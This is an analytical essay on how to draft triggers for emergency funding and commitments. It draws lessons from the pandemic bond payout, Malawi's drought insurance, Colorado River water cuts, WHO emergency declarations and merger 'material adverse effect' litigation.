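The terms also required twelve weeks to pass after the outbreak began. Under the terms, the outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China informed WHO of the new virus, so the twelve weeks ended on 24 March. AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company acting as the independent referee, then had to confirm that cases were growing exponentially in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank. Each test required two weeks of data, and reporting the result took three more days.

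The first test failed on 9 April. Artemis suggests it may have failed because the calculation included China, where case numbers were falling. If so, China's success in slowing the virus delayed money for much poorer countries where the virus was still spreading. The second test used data from 31 March to 13 April and passed. AIR dated its report 16 April, but the World Bank says AIR reported on 17 April that COVID-19 had met all the conditions.

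WHO had declared an international emergency eleven weeks earlier, on 30 January. Madhav and colleagues date that declaration to 11 March, when WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic. Neither date affected the bonds because, as the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* points out, the terms didn't refer to WHO declarations.

The payout came mostly from Class B, as the following table shows in millions of dollars.

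| | Bonds | Swaps | Share paid out | Amount paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class A** | 225 | 50 | 16.67% | 45.84 |
| **Class B** | 95 | 55 | 100% | 150.00 |
| **Total** | 320 | 105 | | 195.84 |

Madhav and colleagues call the payment a full payout from Class A, but Class A could lose at most a sixth of its value to a coronavirus. The figures match those of the fund's trustee. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page lists $63.34 million from the swaps on 24 April and $132.51 million from the bonds on 15 May. The facility divided the money among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million, and had transferred all of it by the end of September.

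Whether this was late depends partly on which countries one looks at. When COVID-19 met the conditions, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total, so the money arrived fairly early in their own epidemics. Meenan replies in *The future of pandemic financing* that these cases came from 59 countries and that the signs of a severe international crisis had been clear much earlier.

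### A bad trigger or the wrong event

Most critics blame the facility's trigger. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of several health financing schemes, attributes the facility's failure to poor design and cites research that found the conditions too strict and too slow. Researchers at the Center for Global Development calculate that no payment could arrive in less than about 14 weeks. They compare this with WHO's estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month and $490 million four months later.

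Olga Jonas, an economist who worked at the World Bank for more than three decades, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. Investors charge more when they are more likely to lose their money, so each extra condition makes the insurance cheaper. Meenan thinks cost probably influenced the growth condition. He adds that the bonds might not have paid out even for COVID-19 if WHO's case numbers had followed a slightly different path.

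Madhav and colleagues also criticize the trigger as too complex, but they interpret the Ebola case differently. Because the World Bank had designed the facility for epidemics in several countries, they conclude that the debate should have been about the event definition. On this view, the insurance was right not to pay out for an event it was never meant to cover.

This seems right about Ebola, since lowering the number of deaths required in Congo would have changed nothing. But it doesn't excuse the designers, because the definition conflicted with the facility's purpose of helping to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics. By the time 20 people have died in a second country, the best chance of containing the disease has probably passed. Kim also publicly described a different trigger from the one investors had agreed to, telling an audience of anthropologists in 2017 that money would go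 out with the first case of Ebola.

The delay for COVID-19 came from the trigger's twelve-week wait and growth test, not from the event definition, since COVID-19 was the kind of event the facility was meant to cover. The trigger and the definition therefore explain different failures, and fixing only one would have left the other problem in place.

The designers spent more than two and a half years on the terms and consulted WHO, insurers and risk modellers. But the resulting prospectus ran to 386 pages, and Erikson met people at the World Bank who understood their own part of the scheme but couldn't answer questions about the rest. Madhav and colleagues recommend involving community organizations and a wide range of ministries in defining the event.

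Those people would need a version they could read. For example, the World Bank could have announced that the insurance "pays nothing for an epidemic that stays in one country, however many people it kills". This would probably have started the missing debate in 2017. The Bank might still have kept the definition, because donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the narrow one and a broader one would have cost more. But countries would have known to arrange other funding for a domestic epidemic.

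### A pandemic defined by spread alone

An event definition can also be too broad. Before 2009, several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect when WHO declared phase 6, the highest level on its scale for influenza pandemics. Phase 6 depended on how widely a new virus was spreading among the general population in different regions, regardless of how ill it made people.

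WHO declared phase 6 in June 2009 for a new strain of H1N1 influenza, often called swine flu. Most people who caught it had a mild illness, though it did kill some. The contracts still took effect, committing governments to vaccine purchases planned for a much more dangerous disease. The trigger had worked as written, but it was a false alarm for anyone who had wanted protection against a severe pandemic.

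Recency bias probably played a part. In the preceding years, planners had worried most about H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. If a virus like that had spread around the world, nobody would have needed a separate test of severity.

The vaccine contracts and the pandemic bonds both relied on geographic spread as a sign of danger. A definition that does this can miss a deadly epidemic that barely crosses a border, like the Congolese Ebola epidemic, and can raise a false alarm over a mostly mild one that reaches nearly every country, like the 2009 influenza.

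If the vaccine contracts had included a severity condition, a government that waited for reliable estimates of severity might have received its vaccine after the main wave of infections. Influenza vaccine takes months to produce, and severity is hard to judge in the first weeks because hospitals see the worst cases while many mild ones go uncounted.

A drafter could deal with this by splitting the action. Production would start once the disease had spread widely, and the government could cancel part of the order by a set date if the disease proved mild. The manufacturer would charge for the right to cancel, since it might not be able to sell the reserved capacity to anyone else. The government would have to decide in advance how much it would pay to avoid buying vaccine it didn't need.

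## Choosing an indicator, setting its level and testing it

Once drafters have defined the event, they need an indicator that shows when it is happening. A good indicator rises and falls with the harm it stands for. Madhav and colleagues put this ahead of every other requirement and recommend checking it against historical data. When no published figure tracks the harm closely enough, insurers may calculate an index. For example, the index for the Vita bonds, which protect insurers against a jump in deaths, weights death rates in the general population to reflect the people the insurer covers.

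The figures should also arrive early enough to be useful. People die of an infection weeks after catching it, and laboratories and ministries then take time to confirm and publish the death. If deaths double every week and the published count runs three weeks behind, 160 people will have died by the time the count reaches a threshold of 20.

Earlier signs exist, but they are less reliable guides to how bad things will get. There may be no reliable counts at the start of an outbreak, so Madhav and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no finding may work better, such as whether a new virus is spreading steadily between people. They also discuss paying a country before an outbreak reaches it, when a neighbor has cases. The payment would come even earlier, but a donor would find it hard to defend while the neighbor was short of money.

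The figures should also ideally come from an official source with no stake in the result, but in an epidemic the government that counts the cases may also receive the money or suffer the travel bans. South Africa was the first country to detect and report the omicron variant of COVID-19, and other countries responded by restricting travel from it. A government that expects such restrictions has a reason to look less hard for cases.

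Even figures reported honestly contain errors. Laboratory tests miss some infections and falsely detect others, and the error rate changes as an epidemic goes on and testing expands. Ratios can be worse than counts, because the share of patients who die, for instance, is wrong if either the deaths or the cases are wrong. Testing sewage may help, because it doesn't depend on sick people reaching a clinic. Finding Nipah virus in a city's sewage could be enough for a yes-or-no trigger, but a trigger based on an unusual rise would need a long run of earlier readings.

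For some dangers, nobody collects suitable data. Anyone can look up the magnitude of an earthquake, but the Center for Global Development's *The Can and Can't of Cat Bonds* (2015) points out that a pandemic bond needs credible and timely data on the spread of disease. The institutions that could supply such data would also reduce the need for the bond. A drafter may therefore do more good by paying for the measurements first.

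### How likely the event must be

No indicator is certain, so the drafter has to decide how likely the event must be before anyone acts. Let B be the net benefit of acting if the event is real, and let C be the loss from acting if it isn't. If the event is real with probability p, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is therefore better when p exceeds C/(B + C).

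If B is 9 and C is 1, the bar for acting is 10 percent. Suppose a trigger is checked once a season, a real event occurs in 2 percent of seasons, and the trigger detects 90 percent of real events but also fires in 5 percent of the other seasons. In 1,000 seasons, the trigger will catch 18 of the 20 real events and fire falsely in 49 of the other 980 seasons. Of its 67 firings, 18 are correct, or 27 percent. That is above the 10 percent bar, so acting is right even though nearly three-quarters of the firings are false.

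The responders in the British flood trial wanted warnings to be right 70 percent of the time before doing much, which implies a different ratio. A 70 percent bar makes sense only if the harm from acting needlessly is more than twice the benefit of acting in time. That could be true of evacuating a town, but hardly of checking the pumps.

The next step is to find the indicator level that fits the bar. The table compares three possible thresholds for the same invented trigger, again over 1,000 seasons.

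| Threshold | Real events caught | False alarms | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 12 | 10 | 98 |
| **Middle** | 18 | 49 | 113 |
| **Loose** | 19 | 120 | 51 |

The middle threshold is best. Moving from it to the loose threshold produces 72 more firings, only one of them real. The loose threshold still seems to pass because 14 percent of all its firings are real, but that average includes the firings the middle threshold already produces. A drafter should keep loosening the threshold only while a high enough share of the *additional* firings are real.

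The answer also depends on how common the event is. If real events occurred in 0.5 percent of seasons instead of 2 percent, the chance of a real event when the middle trigger fired would be only 8 percent, and acting on it would no longer be worthwhile. For a danger that has never occurred, nobody can tell 2 percent from 0.5 percent. The formula is still useful because people have to state their estimates of B, C and the base rate to use it, and can argue about each separately.

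If the event takes a form nobody expected, the middle threshold might detect only 30 percent of cases. It would then catch 6 real events instead of 18 and still produce 49 false alarms, and the net saving would fall from 113 to 5.

This loss would be hard to notice. When the trigger fires, the chance of a real event is now 11 percent, still just above the bar, so acting remains correct. When it does not fire, the chance has risen from 0.2 percent to 1.5 percent, still far below the bar. Someone who looked only at the indicator would have no reason to overrule the trigger in either case, and 14 of the 20 events would go unanswered. Loosening the threshold may not help much if the indicator barely responds to the new kind of event.

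### The wrong maize in Malawi

Something similar happened to Malawi in 2016. Its government had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer created to help African governments cover disasters such as failed harvests. Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds* gives the premium as $4.7 million, and the policy could pay up to $30 million. The indicator was the output of a computer model, Africa RiskView, which used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought would affect.

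Drought followed soon after Malawi paid the premium. The government declared a national emergency in April 2016, and a month later the World Food Programme estimated that 6.5 million people would go hungry. Malawi's own assessment committee reached the same figure, according to The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*. The insurer's model estimated 20,000, so no payment was due.

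The government's figure was 325 times the model's, and the insurer agreed to investigate. It found that the model assumed a kind of maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while many farmers had switched to one that takes 90. African Risk Capacity explained that the pattern of rain that season was particularly bad for the faster-growing maize. The slower maize survived the drought, VOA reported, but most farmers hadn't planted it.

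The insurer said that the model, with the growing period corrected, gave "a reasonable representation of the situation on the ground". The new estimate was high enough to release $8.1 million, according to Middle East Insurance Review. That was about a quarter of the maximum cover, or roughly $1.25 for each of the 6.5 million people.

People still disagree about how much of the problem the maize assumption explains. The charity ActionAid, in *The wrong model for resilience*, blamed major defects in the model, the data and the process for deciding on a payout. African Risk Capacity rejected the report, saying that it had worked closely with Malawian experts to adapt the model and that its investigation had confirmed the underlying software was sound. The software may well have been sound, but Malawi had insured itself against hunger, and calculations for the wrong crop did not help it. A model-based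 indicator is only as reliable as the assumptions entered into the model.

The insurer owed Malawi nothing under the original policy. It paid because Malawi had a second estimate from people who didn't use the insurer's model, and because the insurer was willing to revise the policy. A drafter who relies on a model should arrange for an independent estimate in advance and specify who must investigate if it differs widely from the model's.

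### Water cuts on the Colorado River

In Malawi the drafters misjudged what farmers were doing at the time. Scenario misspecification is harder to avoid when the clause has to last for decades, as the rules for sharing the Colorado River did.

The river supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Lake Powell, the upper of its two largest reservoirs, releases water down the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, which supplies Arizona, California and Nevada. These three states share 7.5 million acre-feet in a normal year. An acre-foot covers an acre of land a foot deep, or supplies about three households for a year.

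Between 1999 and 2007, storage in the Colorado River's reservoirs fell from 94 percent of capacity to 54 percent. The federal government had never declared a shortage on the lower river, so nobody knew when it would start cutting deliveries or by how much. In December 2007 it adopted guidelines that tied cuts to Lake Mead's elevation above sea level. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2008), the published decision, says the aim was to let water users know in advance when cuts would come and how large they would be.

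The lake's height is attractive as an indicator because it is easy to measure and the three states had little room to dispute it. Arizona took most of the cuts because California's rights are senior to Arizona's and Nevada's. The Water Education Foundation (2020) gives Arizona's share of the scheduled cuts in acre-feet a year.

| Lake Mead falls to | Arizona's total cut | Share of Arizona's 2.8 million |
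|---|---|---|
| **1,075 feet** | 320,000 | 11% |
| **1,050 feet** | 400,000 | 14% |
| **1,025 feet** | 480,000 | 17% |

Below 1,025 feet the schedule ended, and the government was to consult the states about further cuts.

To test the rules, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, simulated the river up to 2060. It drew the simulated flows from the record of 1906 to 2005, which it cut into 100 overlapping sequences of 53 years, according to *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007), the environmental study behind the decision. The first sequence used the flows of 1906 to 1958, the second those of 1907 to 1959, and so on. Sequences that reached 2005 before their 53 years were complete continued from 1906.

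The hundred sequences overlap heavily, since neighboring ones share 52 of their 53 years. For any future year, the sequences together use each historical year exactly once, so the average flow assumed for both 2008 and 2026 was the average of the past century. The main analysis did not include a river that was gradually drying up.

The Bureau knew about this weakness. It warned in its study that flows could leave the historical range, and cited forecasts that they would fall by 6 to 45 percent by mid-century. It also ran tests with flows reconstructed from tree rings back to the year 762, which include worse droughts than the measured record. But it didn't think anyone could yet turn climate forecasts into flows at the 29 points its model required, so it based the main results on the measured record.

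That was reasonable for comparing sets of rules, since all of them faced the same flows, and the Bureau said its model was not meant to predict the future. It was a weaker basis for deciding how large the cuts should be. The government made the rules temporary, expiring in 2026, partly because of uncertainty about the climate.

### When the river ran drier

Flows were significantly below average in nearly half the years from 2008 to 2025, according to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The 2007 schedule of cuts could do little about this, as a rough budget for Lake Mead shows. Each year the lake has to supply 7.5 million acre-feet to the three states and 1.5 million to Mexico, and evaporation and other losses at and below the lake take about 1.3 million more, for a total of 10.3 million. A standard release from Lake Powell brings in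 8.23 million, and side streams add less than a million. So the lake loses more than a million acre-feet in an ordinary year if everyone takes their full share. The deepest cut on Arizona's schedule was less than half of that, so the schedule could work only if wet years kept refilling the lake.

From 2015 to 2019, Lake Mead's level, which triggered the cuts, also made the river system look healthier than it was. The guidelines required Lake Powell to release 9 million acre-feet a year during that period although little water was flowing into it, according to a critic quoted in the Water Education Foundation's *Milestone Colorado River Management Plan Mostly Worked Amid Epic Drought, Review Finds*. These releases supported Lake Mead's level at Lake Powell's expense.

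The states and the federal government kept adding to the rules. In 2014 they agreed on pilot measures to save water. Under a 2019 drought plan, further contributions began at 1,090 feet for Arizona and Nevada, above the first step of the old schedule, and at 1,045 feet for California. A supplement followed in 2024. The decline continued despite these measures, and by August 2026 the two reservoirs together held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

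The seven states could not agree on what should replace the expiring guidelines. In August 2026 the Interior Department, which includes the Bureau, adopted a ten-year framework and said it expected to issue specific guidelines every two years. The first set, *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), drops the steps at Lake Mead. The three lower states together lose a flat 1.25 million acre-feet in each of 2027 and 2028. If they sign an agreement among themselves, Arizona gives up 760,000 acre-feet of that each year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000.

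Without that agreement, most of the cut falls on Arizona, according to Wyoming Public Media's *New Colorado River rules start Oct. 1* (2026). The states have until 1 January 2027 to sign. In November, KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) described the deal as stalled because California's cities and farms had not agreed on who would save the state's share. Nevada had sued to overturn the federal plan within days of its release. Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts* reports that Arizona joined the lawsuit about eight weeks later, complaining that the four upper states faced no mandatory cuts.

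The department had considered better indicators. One option would have based cuts on the combined contents of Lake Powell and Lake Mead, and another on seven reservoirs together with recent flows. Either would have avoided the problem of water from one lake keeping up the level of the other. A third would have set Lake Powell's releases at 65 percent of the river's three-year average natural flow, which tracks the water supply more directly. But the department preferred short-term rules it could revise, because both reservoirs were close to levels at which the dams may not work properly. Water users now know less about future cuts. In 2008 a farmer in Arizona could look up what would happen in 2020 if Lake Mead fell to 1,050 feet, but no such schedule now exists beyond 2028.

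Lake Mead's level still triggers talks. The department must consult the states if its "most probable" projection shows the lake falling below 1,010 feet within a year. That projection assumes a mid-range inflow, so when it first shows the lake falling below that level, the chance that this will happen is around 50 percent. The formula C/(B + C) gives a threshold of 50 percent only if a needless meeting does as much harm as a timely one prevents. Meetings do little harm compared with running out of water, so a projection that assumes a dry year would be a better trigger for them.

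### Testing a trigger before adopting it

The simplest test is for the drafters to apply the proposed trigger to past events and count the hits, misses and false alarms. They should use the figures available on each date, because later corrections make a trigger look quicker and more accurate than it would have been. They should also set some events aside while choosing the threshold and test it on those afterwards, because a threshold may fit the events used to choose it but fail on others.

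Replaying a trigger against past events proves little when those events are rare. A trigger that catches all ten past events could still have a true miss rate as high as 26 percent, since a trigger that bad would catch ten in a row about one time in twenty. Conditions may also have changed since those events. Malawi's model could have passed a replay of every drought from the years when farmers still grew the slower-maturing maize.

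Modelers simulate events to get more of them. For storms or epidemics, a catalogue may contain thousands of simulated years that vary where an event starts, how fast it spreads and how late the reports arrive. Running the trigger through the catalogue shows how often it would fire and which kinds of events it would miss. This works only if a computer can apply the trigger. Madhav and colleagues note that triggers based on expert judgment are hard to simulate, so insurers may add a margin to the price in case such a trigger fires more often than expected.

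A catalogue also lets the drafters see which assumptions matter. After the Malawi drought, GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk program managed by the World Bank, published a method for this using Africa RiskView. Analysts vary one input at a time, then several together, and record how much the result changes. GFDRR included maize in Malawi among its cases and described the results as preliminary, but even a crude version of this test, with 90-day maize as one of the changes, might have exposed the problem before Malawi paid its premium.

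Somebody has to think of making that change, and one way to find such changes is to start from the failure and work backwards. Banks do this in reverse stress tests, where they assume that the bank has collapsed and ask what could have caused it. For Malawi, the drafters could have asked what would leave millions of people hungry while the model's estimate was a few thousand. Possible answers include a different crop and a sharp rise in food prices after a tolerable harvest. On the Colorado, they could have asked how dry the river would have to be for Lake Mead to keep falling after every scheduled cut. The budget above suggests that an ordinary year would have been dry enough.

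These tests don't measure how likely the failure is, so people can dismiss the result as far-fetched. It helps to have the tests run by someone the failure would hurt, such as the Malawian officials who would have to feed people without the money.

### Signposts and lead times

Adaptive-pathway planners map out several courses of action in advance, rather than look for one rule that will pass every test, and note the conditions under which each course stops working. They then choose indicators, called signposts, that show when to change course. For example, under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting London from flooding, the Environment Agency monitors sea level and other conditions and can bring forward or postpone major works, including a replacement for the Thames Barrier.

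The signpost has to give enough warning for the next measure to be ready. Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen by 100 centimeters, and a new one takes 20 years to build. The decision to build must come at 80 centimeters if the sea rises 1 centimeter a year, and at 60 if it rises 2. The threshold is the limit minus the rise expected during the lead time, so a signpost that shows only the current level will be late whenever the rate increases. A drafter can avoid this by writing the trigger in terms of the years left until the limit is reached.

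Pathways would have suited the Colorado better than a single schedule with an expiry date. In 2007, while the losses were still hypothetical, the states could have agreed on what to do if average flows fell by a tenth or a fifth. They might still have failed to agree, given how badly the talks went once flows had fallen. The method also depends on planners anticipating what to watch, since a signpost for sea level gives no warning of a defect in the barrier's gates.

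### Events outside the simulated range

All these tests estimate how the trigger performs on the kinds of events included in them. Let m be the miss rate for those kinds of events, n the miss rate for other kinds, and q the share of future events that are of other kinds. The overall miss rate is (1 − q)m + qn. If m is 10 percent, n is 70 percent and q is 20 percent, the trigger will miss 22 percent of events, more than twice the 10 percent estimated from the tests.

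Running more simulations gives a more precise value for m but no information about q or n. "No failures in 10,000 simulated years" means that the trigger didn't fail in any year in the catalogue. The real chance of failure could still be higher than 1 in 10,000, because the catalogue may be wrong. Adding stranger events to the catalogue helps with those events and may expose weaknesses that other events share, but the drafters will never know how many kinds of event they have left out.

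They can, however, publish the range they tested, including the driest years, the longest reporting delays and the crops they assumed. The people applying the clause can then see when conditions have moved outside that range, even if they need a separate provision on how to respond. The Bureau of Reclamation published its assumptions in 2007, so any water manager could have checked each year's flow against them. In Malawi, checking what farmers were planting would have shown before the harvest that the model's assumption about crops no longer held.

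## Choosing between a precise rule and an open standard

Lawyers call a trigger such as "over 250 deaths" a rule because the drafter decides in advance what counts, and a trigger such as "a severe outbreak" a standard because somebody decides that after the event.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares how much work rules and standards require. A rule typically takes more work to create, because the drafter has to find out where the line should go. A standard takes more work afterwards, because everyone who wants to comply and any court that applies it must determine what it requires.

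The choice depends on how often the question will come up. Suppose a health department wants to close beaches when the water is unsafe. It could write a precise rule, spending $500,000 to find the right limit for bacteria and then $1,000 on a test for each decision. Or it could write the standard "close the beach when the water is unsafe" for $50,000 and pay experts $10,000 for each decision. The rule costs $450,000 more to write but saves $9,000 per decision, so it pays for itself after 50 decisions, which a busy coast might need in one summer.

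A precise rule also requires the cases to be similar. If the safe limit depended on the current, the season and the source of the pollution, a single number would close some safe beaches and leave some dangerous ones open.

Now suppose the department is writing a trigger for an emergency that has a 10 percent chance of happening once. At the same prices, the expected cost is about $500,000 for the rule and about $51,000 for the standard. Whoever applies the standard will also know what has happened, which the author of a rule has to guess.

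But these costs are tiny next to the harm an emergency can do. The rule's extra $449,000 is worth paying if it would prevent $4.5 million of harm when the emergency comes, and a few days' delay in an epidemic can easily do more harm than that. For a serious emergency, the drafter can mostly ignore the drafting costs and compare the likely errors. The drafter of a rule may guess badly, while the people applying a standard may be slow, biased or under pressure.

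So far this assumes that those people want to apply the standard well. A commitment can't rely on that, because its purpose is to bind people who may later prefer to do something else. A mining company that promises to stop work when the damage becomes "serious" has promised very little if it also decides what is serious. Drafters should prefer a standard when they don't know what is coming and a rule when they don't trust the actor, but in emergencies nobody has seen before, both conditions often hold.

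A drafter can answer the common objection that rules are crude by adding detail, without turning the rule into a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) treats how finely a law distinguishes between cases as a separate question from when those distinctions are made. A rule can be detailed, setting a different death threshold for each disease, and an official can apply a standard crudely by looking only at the death count. Adding detail to a rule helps only with differences the drafter can foresee.

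### How an open trigger fails to bind

WHO's emergency declarations depend on an open standard. Its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern if an event is extraordinary, endangers other countries through international spread, and may require a coordinated international response. A committee of experts advises on each event.

For *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020), Mullen, Potter and colleagues read all 66 statements that WHO had published from these committees, from swine flu in 2009 to the first weeks of COVID-19. They recorded which of the three criteria each committee had relied on, openly or by implication, and the words it had used. They left out press conferences, where the explanations depended on journalists' questions.

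They found that committees applied the criteria inconsistently and often did not explain which ones an event had met. The table shows some of the contrasts. The reason listed for the July 2019 decision comes from a later study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic*.

| Event | What the committee's statement contained | Emergency declared |
|---|---|---|
| **Zika, February 2016** | No mention of a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response | Yes |
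| **Yellow fever, 2016** | A risk to other countries and a need for more international support | No |
| **Ebola in Congo, June 2019** | An extraordinary event, spread to Uganda and a call for more international funding | No |
| **Ebola in Congo, July 2019** | A first case in Goma, a city of two million people | Yes |

In June 2019 the committee described an event that seems to meet all three criteria, then concluded that it did not meet them. It had debated at length how a declaration would affect the response and what unintended consequences might follow. Mullen and colleagues note that committees have seemed reluctant to recommend declarations because other countries may respond with harmful limits on travel and trade, which is a sensible worry but not one of the criteria. The criteria were so open that the committee could consider it without admitting that it had departed from them. WHO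 declared the emergency more than 11 months after the outbreak began.

An open standard can also make an emergency hard to end. WHO declared one over polio in 2014, and by early 2020 the committee had met 21 more times without recommending that it end. The committee reasoned in part that the world was extraordinarily close to eradicating the disease.

These findings concern what committees published, and their private discussions may have been more consistent. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 101 statements up to November 2023 and also finds inconsistency, but a single researcher coded the statements. The two studies disagree about swine flu. Mullen and colleagues record that the first committee treated it as extraordinary, while the later study finds no explicit mention of this in the declaration. Readers evidently have to interpret the statements,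 so it is hard to say exactly how inconsistent the committees were.

The open criteria also had the advantage of letting WHO declare an emergency in 2016 because Zika had appeared alongside clusters of neurological disorders, before anyone had established that the virus caused them. The pandemic bonds' closed list did not include Zika.

*The when is less important than the what* (Fan, Cash and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the yes-or-no declaration with a scale based on objective measurements, like the scale for hurricanes. This short comment relies on Mullen and colleagues for the evidence of inconsistency. A scale would allow a response in proportion to the danger, and funds could use its levels as triggers. But the severity of a new disease may be unclear for weeks, whereas a hurricane's wind speed can be measured from the start. The comment suggests taking this uncertainty into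 account but does not settle how.

In 2024 WHO's member states added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and left out the intermediate level that some had wanted. *To tier or not to tier* quotes critics who called this "a change that made no changes", but the paper itself defends the new level.

### Why merging companies choose vague words

"Material adverse change" clauses in merger agreements, also called "material adverse effect" clauses, let the buyer withdraw if the target company's business collapses between signing and completion. They are vague on purpose. They usually list exceptions, such as a general recession, but rarely set a numerical threshold for "material".

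Albert Choi and George Triantis argue in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010) that the cost of litigating vague terms can be useful, because a buyer who expects an expensive lawsuit will try to back out of the deal only if the damage is bad enough to justify the expense.

Suppose, for example, that a lawsuit to get out of a merger would cost the buyer $30 million. If the target has lost $50 million in value and the buyer has a 10 percent chance of winning, suing would gain an average of $5 million before legal costs, so the buyer completes the merger. If the target has lost $400 million and the chance is 60 percent, suing would gain an average of $240 million, so the buyer sues. A clause that released the buyer whenever quarterly profits fell by 20 percent would be cheaper to enforce, but it might release the buyer after one bad quarter at a healthy company.

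This works because the party that wants to use the clause has enough at stake to pay to test it in court. In an emergency, the people who want a government to act may be patients or residents who can't afford a lawsuit. The government is then protected if it does nothing, however bad the damage is.

### Akorn and Fresenius

The main example of a court deciding what these words mean is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (2018). In April 2017 Fresenius, a German healthcare company, agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. The price was $4.3 billion, according to a summary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles.

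Soon afterwards, Akorn's business "fell off a cliff" (quoted in the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, 2018), mainly because of stronger competition. Fresenius ended the agreement, and Akorn asked the court to force Fresenius to complete the purchase.

The court had to decide whether the fall was material and whether Fresenius had accepted the risk of it. To judge whether it was material, the court could draw on earlier Delaware cases, in which judges had asked whether the damage would matter to a buyer who meant to own the company for years. A few poor quarters would not be enough. The court found that Akorn had suffered a "dramatic, unexpected, and company-specific downturn".

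The words "company-specific" matter because buyers normally accept the risks of the target's industry, including competition. Contracts commonly still let the buyer leave the deal if an industry-wide problem hurts the target much more than its rivals. Competition had affected Akorn significantly more than its competitors, a difference the court could measure by comparing the companies.

Fresenius's case didn't depend on Akorn's financial collapse alone. The court also found that Akorn had misrepresented its compliance with drug regulations, and that the actual compliance problems were serious enough to be expected to cause a material adverse effect on their own. Potter Anderson's *Akorn, Inc., v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* adds that Akorn had broken its promise to keep running the business in the ordinary way.

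Lawyers believe this was the first time a Delaware court had let a buyer leave a merger because of a material adverse effect. Morrison & Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Finds a Material Adverse Event* stresses that the burden of proof remained as high as before. A buyer who reads the earlier cases can predict fairly well that a small decline will not justify leaving, even though the contract contains no number.

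### What an emergency clause lacks

The phrase "material adverse effect" could bind Akorn and Fresenius because an independent court had the final say on what it meant, and the court had earlier cases to follow. WHO's committees advise the same organization that makes the declaration, and no court reviews the decision. Mullen and colleagues point out that the committees have not included experts in global health law, and suggest adding some to keep decisions consistent with earlier ones. But adding them would help little in an emergency unlike any earlier case.

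The court also had two rich opponents, each with a strong reason to find evidence against the other. In a public emergency, there is sometimes only one such party. If an agency uses a vague power to restrict an industry, the industry will probably sue and argue that the agency acted too readily. But the people harmed when an agency fails to act may be scattered or not yet know they are in danger. Courts would then hear much more about false alarms than about failures to act, and an agency that wanted to avoid lawsuits would learn to wait.

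The companies in the Akorn dispute could also wait for a ruling. The expedited trial began on 9 July 2018, according to Bailey Glasser's *Attorney Brian Glasser Breaks Down Akorn v. Fresenius*, and the court ruled twelve weeks later, on 1 October. Both companies could keep operating in the meantime. An epidemic that doubled every week would grow about 4,000-fold in twelve weeks.

A standard is therefore safest where someone independent can interpret it quickly and where waiting does little harm. For a body that must act within days, the legislature could appoint a small independent panel of judges or scientists beforehand to interpret the standard quickly, but the panel would still have no precedents for a new kind of event.

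Even a precisely worded rule can lead to a long dispute. *The Law and Economics of Costly Contracting* (Schwartz and Watson, 2001) argues that courts make complex contracts more expensive to enforce when they look beyond the text for evidence of what the parties intended. Each side then has more to argue about. To limit this cost, a drafter can specify which evidence counts, for example by naming the laboratory whose test results are final.

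### A standard with listed examples

Drafters can combine a precise rule with an open standard by writing a general test and listing some cases that always meet it. Countries already apply such a clause when deciding whether to notify WHO of an outbreak.

The older health regulations required countries to report only three diseases. Under the current ones, which *Global Public Health Security* describes, an official answers four questions about an event: whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of trade or travel restrictions. If any two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. Whatever the answers, it must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza.

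Officials can't argue about whether to report smallpox because it is on the list, and the questions extend the duty to report to diseases that nobody has named. Answering the questions takes judgment, so the regulations include worked examples. Even so, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* that more prescriptive criteria and training for the people who report could improve the results. A drafter should treat the list as more binding than the general test, especially if a country expects travel restrictions after reporting.

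### A number that somebody can rebut

A drafter can also use a number as a presumption, which holds unless somebody proves that it gives the wrong result. American merger law has worked this way since 1963, when the Supreme Court treated a combined market share of at least 30 percent as enough to presume a merger unlawful. The companies may still try to prove that the merger wouldn't harm competition.

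An epidemic fund could presume that twenty confirmed deaths in a month mean a dangerous epidemic. It would then pay unless its managers showed that the deaths had another explanation, such as wider testing that had picked up the usual background of Lassa fever. Below twenty deaths, the fund could presume that there was no epidemic unless a country showed that its hospitals were filling with patients who had an unidentified disease. A fixed threshold would miss that outbreak at least until the count reached twenty.

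The burden of proof matters a great deal because evidence is scarce at the start of an emergency. Suppose that in 60 of every 100 outbreaks, nobody can prove either that the danger is real or that it isn't. If those who want action must prove the danger is real, the fund pays in none of those 60. If twenty deaths create a presumption that the danger is real, the fund pays in every one of the 60 that reaches twenty deaths.

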